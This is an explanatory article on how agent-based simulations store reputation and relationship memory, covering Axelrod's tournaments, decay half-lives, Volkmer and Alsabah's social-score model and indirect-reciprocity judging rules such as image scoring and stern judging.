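# Reputation and relationship memory in simulations of cooperation and aggression

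## What simulated agents remember about one another

Researchers build reputation and relationship memory into computer simulations to study when individuals help, avoid or attack one another. Most of these simulations are agent-based models. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm's *Introduction to agent-based modeling* (2024) defines these as models in which each individual in the system under study (an animal, a person, a firm) is represented by its own agent, and interactions between individuals are represented by interactions between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to models of segregation and cooperation from the 1970s and 1980s.

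An agent consists of variables, such as its position, its store of food or its opinion of a neighbour, and rules that determine what it does next based on those variables and whatever it meets. An agent remembers a theft only in the sense that the program has changed a stored number or label and a rule later uses it. The program applies the rules once per time step, often for thousands of steps, and the modeller looks at how the group has changed.

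Modellers call group patterns emergent when no rule mentions them. In the standard example, which Izquierdo and colleagues work through, 133 blue and 133 orange agents start at random places on a grid of 400 cells. In each step, one agent with too few neighbours of its own colour moves to a random empty cell. No rule mentions segregated districts, but if agents require only 40% of their neighbours to share their colour, the average agent ends up with about 83%. A requirement of 30% still produces about 75%.

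In nearly every such model, chance determines who meets whom and whether an agent mistakenly does the opposite of what its rule prescribes. The program draws these events from a random-number generator, whose starting number, the random seed, fixes the whole sequence. Rerunning the model with the same seed reproduces the history exactly, and changing the seed produces a different history under the same rules. Because each run is a single sample, finding out what the rules produce requires running the model under many seeds and looking at the spread of results.

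### The games agents play

Many simulations of cooperation reduce an encounter to a small game with fixed payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever its partner does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They also do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, since over two rounds each gets 6 instead of 5.

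Each agent does best by defecting if the two never meet again, but if they do, each can base its next move on how the other behaved. This is called direct reciprocity. The simplest well-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. He invited academics and readers of computer hobby magazines to send in programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he played every entry against every other. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which beat a field of 14 and then a field of 63. But Axelrod's ranking came from a single run. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the second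 tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, third in Axelrod's ranking, won about 31%, so a different random seed might have produced a different winner.

Tit-for-tat's victory also depended on error-free play and on which strategies it competed against. When Knight and colleagues let 1% of moves flip by accident, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and Borufsen's entry overtook tit-for-tat. In an enlarged field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's was again the highest-placed of the original entries, at sixteenth.

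Tit-for-tat stores only its partner's last move. Borufsen's program behaves much like it, but every 25 turns it also reviews how often the partner has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the partner appears random or mostly uncooperative. Danny Champion's entry counts the partner's cooperative moves, but its code never set the counter to zero, so one opponent's cooperation could carry over into the next match and benefit a different opponent. Knight and colleagues corrected the code. It is unclear whether the error affected Axelrod's published ranking.

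In the even simpler donation game, one agent, the donor, can give another agent a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, and the recipient makes no choice. The donor does better by giving nothing in a single game, as *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) notes, so a reason to give can arise only from what happens in later games. When two agents decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the form that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses. With b = 5 and c = 1, each agent gains 4 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, it loses 1 and its partner gains 5.

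Not every prisoner's dilemma can be written as a donation game, which matters when comparing results across papers. In the donation game, refusing to help always saves exactly the cost c, whatever the other agent does. In Axelrod's game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting instead of cooperating gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, so no choice of benefit b and cost c reproduces it.

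### Relationship memory and reputation

Tit-for-tat can work only between agents that meet repeatedly. In a large population, most encounters may be with strangers, and an agent needs some other source of information about them.

Relationship memory is an agent's record of its own dealings with one particular other agent. A reputation is an opinion about an agent that rests at least partly on what that agent did to others. If agent B steals food from agent A, A's record of the theft is relationship memory, and if A then refuses to share with B, that is direct reciprocity. If agent C, who lost nothing, saw or heard about the theft and also refuses to share with B, C is acting on B's reputation. This is indirect reciprocity, which means treating an agent according to how it treated others. Indirect reciprocity can also reward help. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024)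 describes it as helping someone because this makes it more likely that someone else will help the helper later. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), reputation researchers favour the donation game because it removes direct reciprocity and leaves only the problem of how an observer should revise its opinion of a donor after one act.

Relationship memory and reputation differ in where the information comes from. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, list three ways of learning about others: direct experience, observation and transmitted information. An agent's opinion of another is relationship memory if it comes only from direct experience, and reputation if any of it comes from the other two. Giardini and colleagues draw the line differently, using "image" for an agent's own evaluation of another and "reputation" for what circulates in the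 group, whether or not the agents passing it on believe it.

In practice, reputation and relationship memory often differ in how much a program must store. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each agent carries a single label, good or bad. A partner sees the label with a certain probability and otherwise treats the agent as good. A hundred agents need a hundred labels. Image scoring, the classic scheme, uses a public number instead of a label. Relationship memory needs one record for each ordered pair, or 9,900 for a hundred agents, because A's record of B need not match B's record of A.

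### Five ways to store a relationship

Suppose agents A and B meet four times. B shares food twice, steals, and then shares again. Published models record this history in at least five ways, and A's treatment of B depends on which one is used.

The crudest form of memory is a permanent flag. Agent A marks agent B as a cheater at B's first offence and never removes the mark. *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) uses labels of this sort. Agents that normally respect others' property stop respecting the property of known cheaters, which penalises cheating.

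A running tally adds one for each friendly act and subtracts one for each hostile act. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) mentions eBay as a site that simply added up its ratings.

The proportion of acts that were cooperative is undefined for a stranger, with whom there are no past acts to count, and is 1.0 both for a partner who cooperated once out of once and for one who cooperated ten times out of ten. Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, therefore replaced it with a version of Laplace's rule of succession, (c + 1) / (c + d + 2), where c counts cooperative acts and d hostile ones. This treats every pair as if it had begun with one act of each kind. One cooperation out of one now gives 0.67, ten out of ten gives 0.92, and a stranger starts at 0.5.

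*Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) uses a social score that ranges from −1 to +1, with positive values for friends and negative values for enemies. A friendly act adds 0.1 and an attack subtracts 0.1.

The last option is to store positive and negative experience separately, as a pair (r, s). Jøsang and Ismail do this and also allow fractions. A half-satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to both r and s, and a valuable transaction can carry more weight than a trivial one.

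Act by act, with the social score starting at zero, A's record of B develops like this:

| Record | Share | Share | Theft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent flag | none | none | cheater | cheater |
| Running tally | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Plain proportion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Corrected proportion | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Social score, steps of 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
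| Separate records (r, s) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

So the same four acts make B a cheater in one model, a partner with an estimated two-in-three chance of cooperating in another, and an acquaintance a fifth of the way to the closest possible friendship in a third. Part of the gap between the last two results comes from their scales. A value of 0.67 between 0 and 1 corresponds to +0.33 between −1 and +1, the same rating that Jøsang and Ismail's formula, (r − s) / (r + s + 2), gives for the pair (3, 1). The rest comes from the step size, which the modeller chooses. With steps of 0.25, the social score would be +0.5 instead of +0.2.

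A permanent cheater flag is risky when agents make mistakes. *Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Görkem and Bingol, 2021) simulates basically cooperative agents that defect in one game out of ten, with random matching that gives each pair about thirty games. Such an agent has a 34% chance of defecting at least once in four games and a 96% chance in thirty. With a permanent flag, nearly every partner would eventually remember nearly every cooperator as a cheater.

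Görkem and Bingol's agents use the corrected proportion, which is much milder, but they can still get stuck in the same way. Suppose an agent plays only with partners it rates above 0.5. If a partner defects at their first meeting, its rating falls to 1/3, and the agent refuses to play with it again and so gets no new evidence. A cooperator that defected once by mistake stays blacklisted until the other agent forgets it. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that takes a defector for a cooperator keeps playing and soon finds out. Cooperators did best with a threshold of 0.3, which allows another game after a defection at the first meeting.

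Cinar and Bingol point out that the plain and corrected proportions always fall on the same side of 0.5, so an agent that uses 0.5 as its threshold makes the same decision with either. The correction can affect the decision when an agent averages the opinions of several others or uses a different threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, B passes with the plain proportion of 0.75 but fails with the corrected proportion of 0.67.

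Once a social score reaches its upper or lower limit, it gives more weight to recent events than to earlier ones. Ten friendly acts worth 0.1 each raise the score from 0 to its maximum of +1, and further kindness doesn't change it. If B shares thirty times and then steals ten times, the score rises to +1 and then falls to 0. If the ten thefts come first, the score ends at +1. In either order, a simple tally is +20 and the proportion of friendly acts is 0.75.

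Storing the pair (r, s) takes one more number than storing the tally or either proportion, but it preserves the most information. A modeller can compute the tally and both proportions from the pair, but cannot recover the pair from any one of them. The corrected proportion is 0.67 both after B's first share and after all four acts, and the tally is +2 both after two shares and after all four acts, which include a theft. Only the pair distinguishes a partner A hardly knows from one A knows to be mostly reliable.

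### Forgetting and the half-life

Apart from what a ceiling cuts off, these records last unless the modeller adds a rule to make them fade. A common rule is exponential decay, in which the program multiplies the stored number at every time step by a constant f between 0 and 1, called the retention factor. If nothing new happens, a score s becomes s × fᵗ after t steps.

The retention factor is hard to read on its face, and the half-life, the time a score takes to fall to half its size, is easier. Call it h. By definition fʰ = 1/2. Taking natural logarithms on both sides gives h × ln f = −ln 2, and so

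h = ln 2 / (−ln f).

The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. Volkmer and Alsabah use f = 0.9995 for friendly relationships and f = 0.9992 for hostile ones. This small difference in f gives half-lives of about 1,386 time steps for friendly relationships and 866 for hostile ones. When f is close to 1, the half-life is approximately 0.69 / (1 − f).

Volkmer and Alsabah call f a "forgetting rate", but a higher f means slower forgetting, and the fraction lost per step is 1 − f. They wanted their agents to forget hostility faster than friendship, so they gave hostility the lower f. A reader who took the term literally would wrongly conclude that agents lose 99.95% of a friendship at every step and that friendships fade faster than grudges. Jøsang and Ismail's "forgetting factor" works the same way, with nothing fading at 1 and only the latest rating counting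 at 0.

Models also differ in when they apply the decay. Volkmer and Alsabah apply it at every time step, so two agents that stop meeting drift back towards indifference. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) applies it only when a new observation arrives, and an event n observations back carries the weight fⁿ. An absent partner therefore keeps its standing indefinitely, and the half-life is measured in encounters.

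ElSalamouny and colleagues give a worked example. After five good acts and no bad one, the corrected proportion without decay is 0.86, and one bad act lowers it to 0.75. With a retention factor (f) of 0.5, the estimate is only 0.75 after the five good acts and just under 0.5 after the bad one. The decaying record responds faster when a partner's behavior changes, but it also limits how certain an agent can become. The weights 1 + f + f² + … never add up to more than 1 / (1 − f), so with f = 0.9 an agent can never hold more evidence than ten fresh observations would supply, however long it has known its partner. If the partner's character never changes, discounting the past only loses information, as ElSalamouny and colleagues say.

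Decay affects the five records differently. A tally and a social score shrink towards zero. With separate records, the program shrinks r and s together, so the corrected proportion drifts back to 0.5, the value for a stranger. The plain proportion stays the same because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. A flag has no number to multiply, so the program can only keep or delete it.

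### The loop

Whatever record a modeller chooses, the simulation repeats the same cycle. Two agents come within reach of each other, or the program pairs them at random. Each looks up its record of the other, or applies a rule for strangers if it has none. Each then helps, refuses, attacks or walks away, and updates its record based on what the other did, while old records fade.

The models differ in how they carry out these steps. In Görkem and Bingol's simulations an agent may refuse to play, which skips the update. Their agents also forget differently, because each can remember only a limited number of partners and, when its memory is full, deletes one entirely to make room for a newcomer. Volkmer and Alsabah's program fades all scores at the start of a time step, before the agents look around and act, so a new act enters the record at full weight. If the fading came straight after the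 update, the new act would immediately be multiplied by f. With f at 0.9995 the difference would be negligible, but at 0.5 a theft would lose half its weight in the step in which it happened.

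## A complete social-score model, step by step

The social score and the two retention factors described earlier come from Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation, which combines most of these mechanisms in one program. Its agents rate one another, let the ratings fade, gossip, and choose between helping and attacking. The appendix lists nearly every number the program uses, so a reader can work out by hand what an agent gains by hitting a friend or an enemy, and from that, how much of the published result follows from the chosen numbers alone.

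The agents live on a map of hexagonal tiles. The full version has two groups of ten agents, each with a home area, and all the food appears on contested ground between the two areas. Agents can enter the other group's home area. Each agent sees four tiles in every direction. It can explore, look for food, ask for food or healing, provide either, exchange information, attack or flee.

### Needs as leaking tanks

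The agents act to satisfy needs. The design follows PSI theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg developed over four decades. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) presents the theory as a formal model of how thinking, motivation and emotion interact. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) explains that a need becomes active when it departs from a set point, and that people differ in their set points. It lists existential needs (thirst, hunger, avoiding pain), sexuality, affiliation, certainty and competence. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents have no sexual needs, and their existential needs are energy and pain avoidance. Affiliation is the need to belong, certainty the need for a predictable world, and competence the need to feel able to cope.

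Affiliation is the important addition for simulating relationships. In *Der agentenorientierte, sozionische Ansatz mit PSI*, Dörner, Levi and colleagues had proposed giving it to their simulated agents to see whether bonds, groups, altruism and conflict would develop from it.

Each need is a number, which Volkmer and Alsabah compare to the level in a leaking tank. The set value is about 0.8 for most needs and 1 for competence. The level drops a little at every time step, and events raise or lower it. A need's strength depends on its shortfall, which is the set value minus the current level, or zero if the tank is full. The program multiplies the shortfall by 3 for pain avoidance, by 2 for energy and by 1 for the others.

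The appendix almost certainly swaps the mean and standard deviation of the leak. It gives a mean of 0.00033 per step and a standard deviation of 0.005, but the leaks it lists for individual agents are all near 0.005. This matters to anyone rebuilding the model, because a tank filled to 0.8 lasts 160 steps with a leak of 0.005 and about 2,400 steps with a leak of 0.00033. The mean and standard deviation of the damage from a blow look swapped too, since a mean of 1.83 and a standard deviation of 6.5 would make about four blows in ten do negative damage.

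### Where a score starts and how it moves

When two agents first meet, each draws a score for the other from a normal distribution. The mean is 0.75 for a member of its own group. For a member of the other group, it is −0.9 in one version of the model and −0.5 in another. The standard deviation is 0.05 in every case. The main text swaps the mean and standard deviation for the other group, giving a standard deviation of −0.9, which is impossible because a standard deviation cannot be negative, but the appendix gives them correctly.

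A starting score of −0.9 is a prejudice attached to a group label. It is neither relationship memory nor reputation, because it isn't based on anything the other agent has done. Experience then shifts the score in steps of 0.1.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting score, own group | 0.75 |
| Starting score, other group | −0.9 or −0.5 |
| Friendly act (talk, food, healing) | +0.1 |
| Attack | −0.1 |
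| Retention factor, positive scores | 0.9995 |
| Retention factor, negative scores | 0.9992 |
| Weight of gossip about an agent the listener knows | 0.8 |
| Weight of gossip about an agent the listener does not know | 0.4 |

With steps of this size, one event rarely changes a relationship. An agent must attack a teammate eight times to lower the teammate's score for it from 0.75 to below zero. An agent from the other group, starting at −0.9, needs ten friendly acts to reach +0.1.

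Scores fade only slightly at each step, but the losses add up. A friendship at the maximum of 1 loses 0.0005 per step, so one friendly act every 200 steps is enough to keep it there. Hostility fades faster, and holding a score at −0.9 takes an attack about every 139 steps. Agents that avoid each other will not meet that often, so their hostility will weaken.

### What an attack is worth

The score influences behaviour by changing the rewards of social acts. A successful attack has a basic payoff of +0.35 competence, +0.35 certainty and −0.25 affiliation. If s is the attacker's score for the victim, the program multiplies affiliation by s + 1 and certainty by −s³, and leaves competence unchanged.

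The factor s + 1 runs from 0 for a complete enemy to 2 for the closest friend, so an agent loses much more belonging by hurting a friend than by hurting an enemy. Volkmer and Alsabah explain the other factor, −s³, by the attack's effect on the agent's beliefs. A fight with an enemy raises certainty by confirming that the other is an enemy, whereas a fight with a friend contradicts what the agent believed. For s = −0.9 the factor is 0.729, which gives a certainty reward of 0.35 × 0.729 = 0.255. Because s is cubed, mild hostility produces much less reward. At s = −0.5 the factor is only 0.125 and the reward is 0.044.

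The table shows this for four scores and compares the attack with a friendly exchange of information. The exchange has a basic payoff of +0.2 affiliation, +0.05 certainty and +0.05 competence, and only the affiliation payoff depends on the score.

| | s = −0.9 | s = −0.5 | s = 0 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: affiliation | −0.025 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Attack: certainty | +0.255 | +0.044 | 0 | −0.148 |
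| Attack: competence | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Attack: sum | +0.58 | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.24 |
| Talk: affiliation | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Talk: sum | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.45 |

The sums are a fair guide only for an agent that is equally short of all three needs. The agent multiplies each expected payoff by its shortfall in that need and adds up the products. It then adds an urgency term, which rises when, for example, food is nearby. Finally, it multiplies the total by the average of its current competence level and its estimate of how likely the action is to succeed. That estimate starts at 1. The agent picks the action with the highest result, but a new action must beat the current one by more than 0.02. Without this margin, agents would keep switching between actions.

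Suppose an agent is 0.3 short of affiliation, 0.2 short of certainty and 0.3 short of competence, which puts its competence level at 0.7. Ignore urgency, and suppose the agent expects every action to succeed and pay what the table lists. Attacking an agent it rates −0.9 is worth

0.3 × (−0.025) + 0.2 × 0.255 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.149,

and multiplying by 0.85, the average of 0.7 and 1, gives 0.126. Talking to a friend it rates 0.75 comes to 0.111 by the same method. If the agent is idle, it attacks. If it is already talking to its friend, it keeps talking, because the attack wins by only 0.016. And if it rates the other agent −0.5 instead of −0.9, the attack is worth just 0.065 and talking wins easily.

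A low score makes an attack more attractive, but the state of the tanks can outweigh it. The score affects only the affiliation and certainty payoffs, and the program multiplies each of these by the shortfall in its tank. When both tanks are full, these payoffs are zero, so an agent short of competence gains as much from attacking its best friend as from attacking its worst enemy.

The certainty factor may reward failed attacks on friends, although it is meant to make attacks on friends unsettling. A failed attack has a basic certainty payoff of −0.3. If the program also multiplies this by −s³, as the paper's description implies, the payoff becomes positive when the target is a friend. An agent that attacks a friend rated 0.75 and fails would gain 0.127 of certainty.

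### One group, then two

Volkmer and Alsabah ran three scenarios. In the first, one group is alone on the map. The second adds another group, with scores between the groups starting around −0.9, and the third uses −0.5 instead. They generated three pairs of teams, whose members differ slightly in set values and leaks, and ran each pair under three random seeds. That makes nine runs per scenario, each 5,000 steps long.

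In the single-group case, some groups began by exploring and others by attacking their own teammates. The explorers were short of both certainty and competence, while the attackers had full certainty tanks and were short only of competence. The payoffs explain the split. If competence is the only need, attacking brings 0.35 and exploring 0.25. If certainty is equally short, exploring also adds 0.3 of certainty, for a total of 0.55, while attacking a teammate brings only about 0.20. Scores of 0.75 for teammates did not prevent the early attacks, because a score acts through needs that were already full.

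Dörner and colleagues had described something similar in a lone PSI agent, a steam-powered robot named James that searches an island for fuel. When James's certainty is high and its competence low, it may seek adventure and put itself in risky situations. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents have neighbours, and hitting a neighbour is the most rewarding adventure available to them.

The fighting soon died down, and attacks were rare afterward. An agent that attacks a teammate loses 0.44 of affiliation, more than half a full tank, and the victim may hit back. Healing an injured teammate restores affiliation, so the groups that had started with violence turned to healing one another.

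Agents then settled into pairs. Talking to a friend rated 0.75 brings 0.35 of affiliation, and each talk adds 0.1 to the score, which makes the next one more rewarding. After three talks the score is at its maximum and a talk brings 0.4. Meanwhile the scores for everyone else fade. A pair stood near a food source and exchanged information until one partner got hungry, and the other followed it to the food. The pair split up only when the nearby food ran out. Nearly all of this talk was about locations. Exchanging opinions of one another has a similar payoff, and Volkmer and Alsabah could not explain why agents did it so seldom.

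Some violence came later, and Volkmer and Alsabah give an example of how it could arise. Agent C, short of affiliation, tries to join a conversation between agents A and B, who turn it away. Each refusal lowers C's competence by 0.2, so five empty a full tank, and eventually C may attack. Volkmer and Alsabah call this revenge and see a mixture of frustration and envy in it. But the update rules they describe lower a score after an attack, not after a refusal. So C can become violent without remembering who turned it away, because its competence tank is low and an attack is the fastest way to fill it. That makes its attack a poor example of retaliation, which depends on remembering an injury.

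With a second group on the map and starting scores of −0.9, agents fought more overall. Fighting still began within the groups, for the same reason as before. Once the groups met, agents directed most of their attacks at the other side, where an attack lowers the attacker's affiliation by 0.025 instead of 0.44. The typical attacker was alone and low on both certainty and competence. Even so, agents mostly ignored the other group, and pairs from both sides talked and ate near one another peacefully. Volkmer and Alsabah had expected more conflict.

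In four of the nine runs, some agents from the two groups interacted peacefully. This usually began when a lone agent short of affiliation met a member of the other group with nobody else in sight. Talking to someone rated −0.9 brings only 0.02 of affiliation, but an attack would lower affiliation further. Each talk raises the score, so the next one brings more affiliation, and sometimes the two agents end up as a pair. One such friendship, between agents named Denica and Marlayna, was strong at the end of its run.

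With starting scores of −0.5 there were fewer attacks and more friendly contacts between the groups, and cross-group relationships formed in every run.

Volkmer and Alsabah also report that adding a second group made each group more cohesive, meaning that the average score among its members was higher. Their abstract credits the out-group bias, but their experiment does not separate the effect of the bias from that of the ten extra agents. The paper gives a single rate at which food appears, so twenty agents probably had less food each than ten. They explain that agents had to move around more to find food and avoid adversaries, which broke up the pairs and brought them into contact with more teammates. The search for food would do some of that even if the newcomers were friendly. They did not include a run with a second group that starts at 0.75, which would show how much the hostility adds.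 They also compare the scenarios through charts and verbal descriptions, without averages over the nine runs, so it is hard to tell how large the difference in cohesion is relative to the variation between seeds.

### Did hostility soften?

At the end of most runs with two hostile groups, the scores between them were close to zero. Volkmer and Alsabah suggest this means the boundary had softened, which might allow the groups to merge in future.

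The retention factor alone produces the same result. At 866 steps each, a run of 5,000 steps covers nearly six half-lives of a negative score. Two agents that meet once at the start, rate each other −0.9 and never come into contact again end up at

−0.9 × 0.9992⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ −0.016.

If two agents never interact, a starting score of −0.5 decays to −0.009 by step 5,000. A network chart drawn at that step will show hardly any hostility between them, however they would have behaved if they had met again. Friendships fade more slowly, so two teammates who start at 0.75 and never interact finish at 0.06. Both changes come from decay alone, so the loss of hostility is not evidence of reconciliation.

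Volkmer and Alsabah made hostility fade faster on the basis of psychological research, but the effect does not require this difference. If negative scores had the same retention factor as positive ones, 0.9995, a score of −0.9 would still shrink to −0.07 by the end of a run. The factor would have to be about 0.99986 for half of the original hostility to remain.

Fading changes what agents do, though, and this may help explain why the groups got along better than expected. The certainty reward for attacking depends on the cube of the score, so it fades three times as fast, with a half-life of about 289 steps. After 1,000 steps without contact, a score of −0.9 has become −0.40 and that reward has dropped from 0.255 to 0.023. For an agent equally short of affiliation, certainty and competence, −0.40 is also roughly where talking to the other agent becomes as attractive as attacking it. A score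 that starts at −0.5 reaches −0.40 in under 300 steps. On these numbers alone, one would expect more cross-group friendships in the milder scenario, as happened. But Volkmer and Alsabah built this softening of hostility into the forgetting rule, so it isn't evidence of whether the groups' dealings with each other improved.

A positive score between members of opposing groups is better evidence. Fading multiplies a negative score by 0.9992, which brings it closer to zero but never past it, so something else must have raised it, usually a series of friendly acts, as with Denica and Marlayna. Fading still makes such friendships easier to form. A pair at −0.9 needs ten friendly acts to reach a positive score, but only five after 1,000 steps of avoidance.

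### One conversation against eight kindnesses

Gossip can also push a score past zero, without any contact between the two agents concerned. When an agent hears an opinion about someone it already knows, the program computes

new score = 0.2 × own score + 0.8 × speaker's score.

Suppose A rates C at +0.5 and talks to B, who rates C at −0.5. A's new score for C is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3. A now sees C as an enemy instead of a friend, though C has done nothing, and C needs eight friendly acts to get back to +0.5. If A hears the same opinion from B again, the score drops to −0.46. Gossip can also work in C's favour. An agent that rates C at −0.9 and hears +0.5 from a teammate moves to +0.22.

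The formula doesn't include the listener's rating of the speaker, so an enemy's opinion counts as much as a friend's, though enemies seldom talk. It also doesn't include how many times the listener has met C.

Volkmer and Alsabah multiply an opinion about an unknown agent by 0.4, which oddly makes a listener more cautious about hearsay when it knows nothing than when it has its own experience. For information about locations, the weight is only 0.1. They call all of these numbers discount factors, and they may have meant 0.8 to be the share of its own opinion that a listener keeps. In that case A would end up at +0.3 and would still like C. The program is public, and its code would show which version ran.

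Because of the smaller weight, hearing bad things about an enemy makes an agent less hostile to it than hearing nothing, unless the program overwrites the stored score when the two first meet. Suppose a teammate rates a member of the other group −0.9 and tells an agent that has not yet met that member. The agent stores 0.4 × (−0.9) = −0.36. If it had met the stranger without hearing anything, it would have started at about −0.9.

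This probably mattered little in the published runs, because agents rarely exchanged opinions of one another. It would matter a lot in a model that reused the weights and had agents gossip often.

### Numbers set by hand

Volkmer and Alsabah chose the functions s + 1 and −s³ by what they call "an intuitive approach", without direct support from psychological research, and leave checking them to later work. They set the rate at which food appears and the size of the leaks by trial and error. They gave successful attacks a higher competence reward than any other action, which led directly to the violence at the start of the runs. They recommend further calibration of the payoffs and leaks, and suggest changing the social actions so that agents spend less time with their best friends. They also propose comparing the agents' behaviour with that of animals and people, which they have not done.

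The choice of function matters as much as the choice of numbers. A certainty factor of −s would be just as intuitive as −s³, since it also rewards attacks on enemies and penalises attacks on friends. With −s, the sum for an attack at a score of −0.9 would rise only from 0.58 to 0.64. At −0.5 it would rise from 0.27 to 0.40, close to the 0.45 an agent gets from talking to a friend, and there would probably have been a good deal more fighting in the milder scenario.

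## Choosing the rule that judges an action

An agent that acts on reputation needs a rule for rating what it sees one agent do to another. The simplest rule adds a point for every kindness and takes one off for every refusal. It therefore lowers the score of an agent that turns away a known cheat, although that refusal could be punishment rather than meanness. Most of the rules that modellers have proposed since 1998 differ in how they treat such refusals, and whether a simulated group keeps cooperating often depends on which rule its agents use.

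### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every agent a public score from −5 to +5. Scores start at 0, and agents play the donation game in random pairs. The donor's score rises by one if it helps and falls by one if it refuses, while the recipient's score stays the same. Each agent's strategy is a number k between −5 and +6, and the agent helps only recipients whose score is at least k. An agent with k = −5 helps everyone, and one with k = +6 helps nobody.

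In one run, 100 agents with random strategies had about 2.5 interactions each per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. By generation 166, every agent had k = 0, meaning they helped anyone whose score was not negative, including newcomers. The same two agents almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

Every agent in that run knew every score. In another version, only the recipient and about ten random onlookers learned what a donor had done, so a smaller share of agents knew about each action in larger groups. Over long runs, cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

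Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how much agents must know about one another. They used a simpler model with two labels, good for an agent that helped on its last turn as donor and bad for one that refused. Discriminators are agents that help good partners and refuse bad ones. They know a partner's label with probability q, and treat a partner as good if they know nothing about it. Among discriminators, a bad label costs an agent the benefit b only when the donor it meets knows the label. A good label is therefore worth q × b, on average, until the agent's next turn as donor, and earning it costs c. Helping pays only if qb > c, or

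q > c / b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, agents must know more than a fifth of the labels. If q is the fraction they know, a good label is worth bq, which is 1.5 at q = 0.3 but only 0.5, less than c, at q = 0.1. Agents must also live long enough to benefit from a good label. The average number of rounds per generation has to exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c), which is 1.5 if agents know every label, 5 at q = 0.3 and 9 at q = 0.25.

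Even when these conditions hold, cooperation may not last. Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand take a random strategy, and the population went through endless cycles. When nearly everyone has a good score, an agent that helps everybody behaves almost exactly like a discriminator, so selection doesn't remove it and its numbers drift at random. Once such agents are common, defectors can exploit them and take over, until discriminators displace the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers, so a modeller who leaves them out will make image scoring look more stable than it is.

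Griffiths and Oren (2023), in *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game*, reran Nowak and Sigmund's model with error rates of up to 20% and without the bonus of 0.1 per interaction that had been added to avoid negative payoffs. Cooperation survived small error rates, but average payoffs fell steeply as errors became more common. Misperceiving an act did more damage than failing to carry one out.

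### What it costs to refuse a cheat

Nowak and Sigmund noted that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses a low-scoring agent. Suppose again that b = 5 and c = 1, that everyone knows every label, and that a good agent meets a known defector. If it helps, it loses 1, keeps its good label and can expect a benefit of 5 before its next turn as donor, for a net gain of 4. If it refuses, it loses nothing but becomes bad and receives nothing. Helping the defector is therefore the better choice, and agents that enforce cooperation get lower payoffs than those that help everybody. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scoring dilemma. It matters less on a scale from −5 to +5, because an agent that drops from +3 to +2 still receives help if its partners require a score of only 0.

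The standing rule, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, removes the penalty. A donor still loses its good reputation for refusing an agent in good standing, but not for refusing one in bad standing. The rule is second-order, meaning that the observer considers the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. *Effect of memory, intolerance, and second-order reputation on cooperation* (Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno, 2020) compares four rules that an observer could apply with this information. The last two columns of the table give the net payoff, calculated as above, for a good agent that meets a bad one.

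| Rule | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Payoff for helping bad | Payoff for refusing bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | +4 | 0 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | +4 | +5 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | −1 | +5 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | −1 | 0 |

Under simple standing, refusing to help a cheat gives an agent a payoff 1 higher than helping, the amount it saves by not helping. Under stern judging the difference is 6, because an agent that helps a cheat also loses its good label. Refusing is also better under shunning, but an agent that meets a cheat loses its good label whether it helps or refuses.

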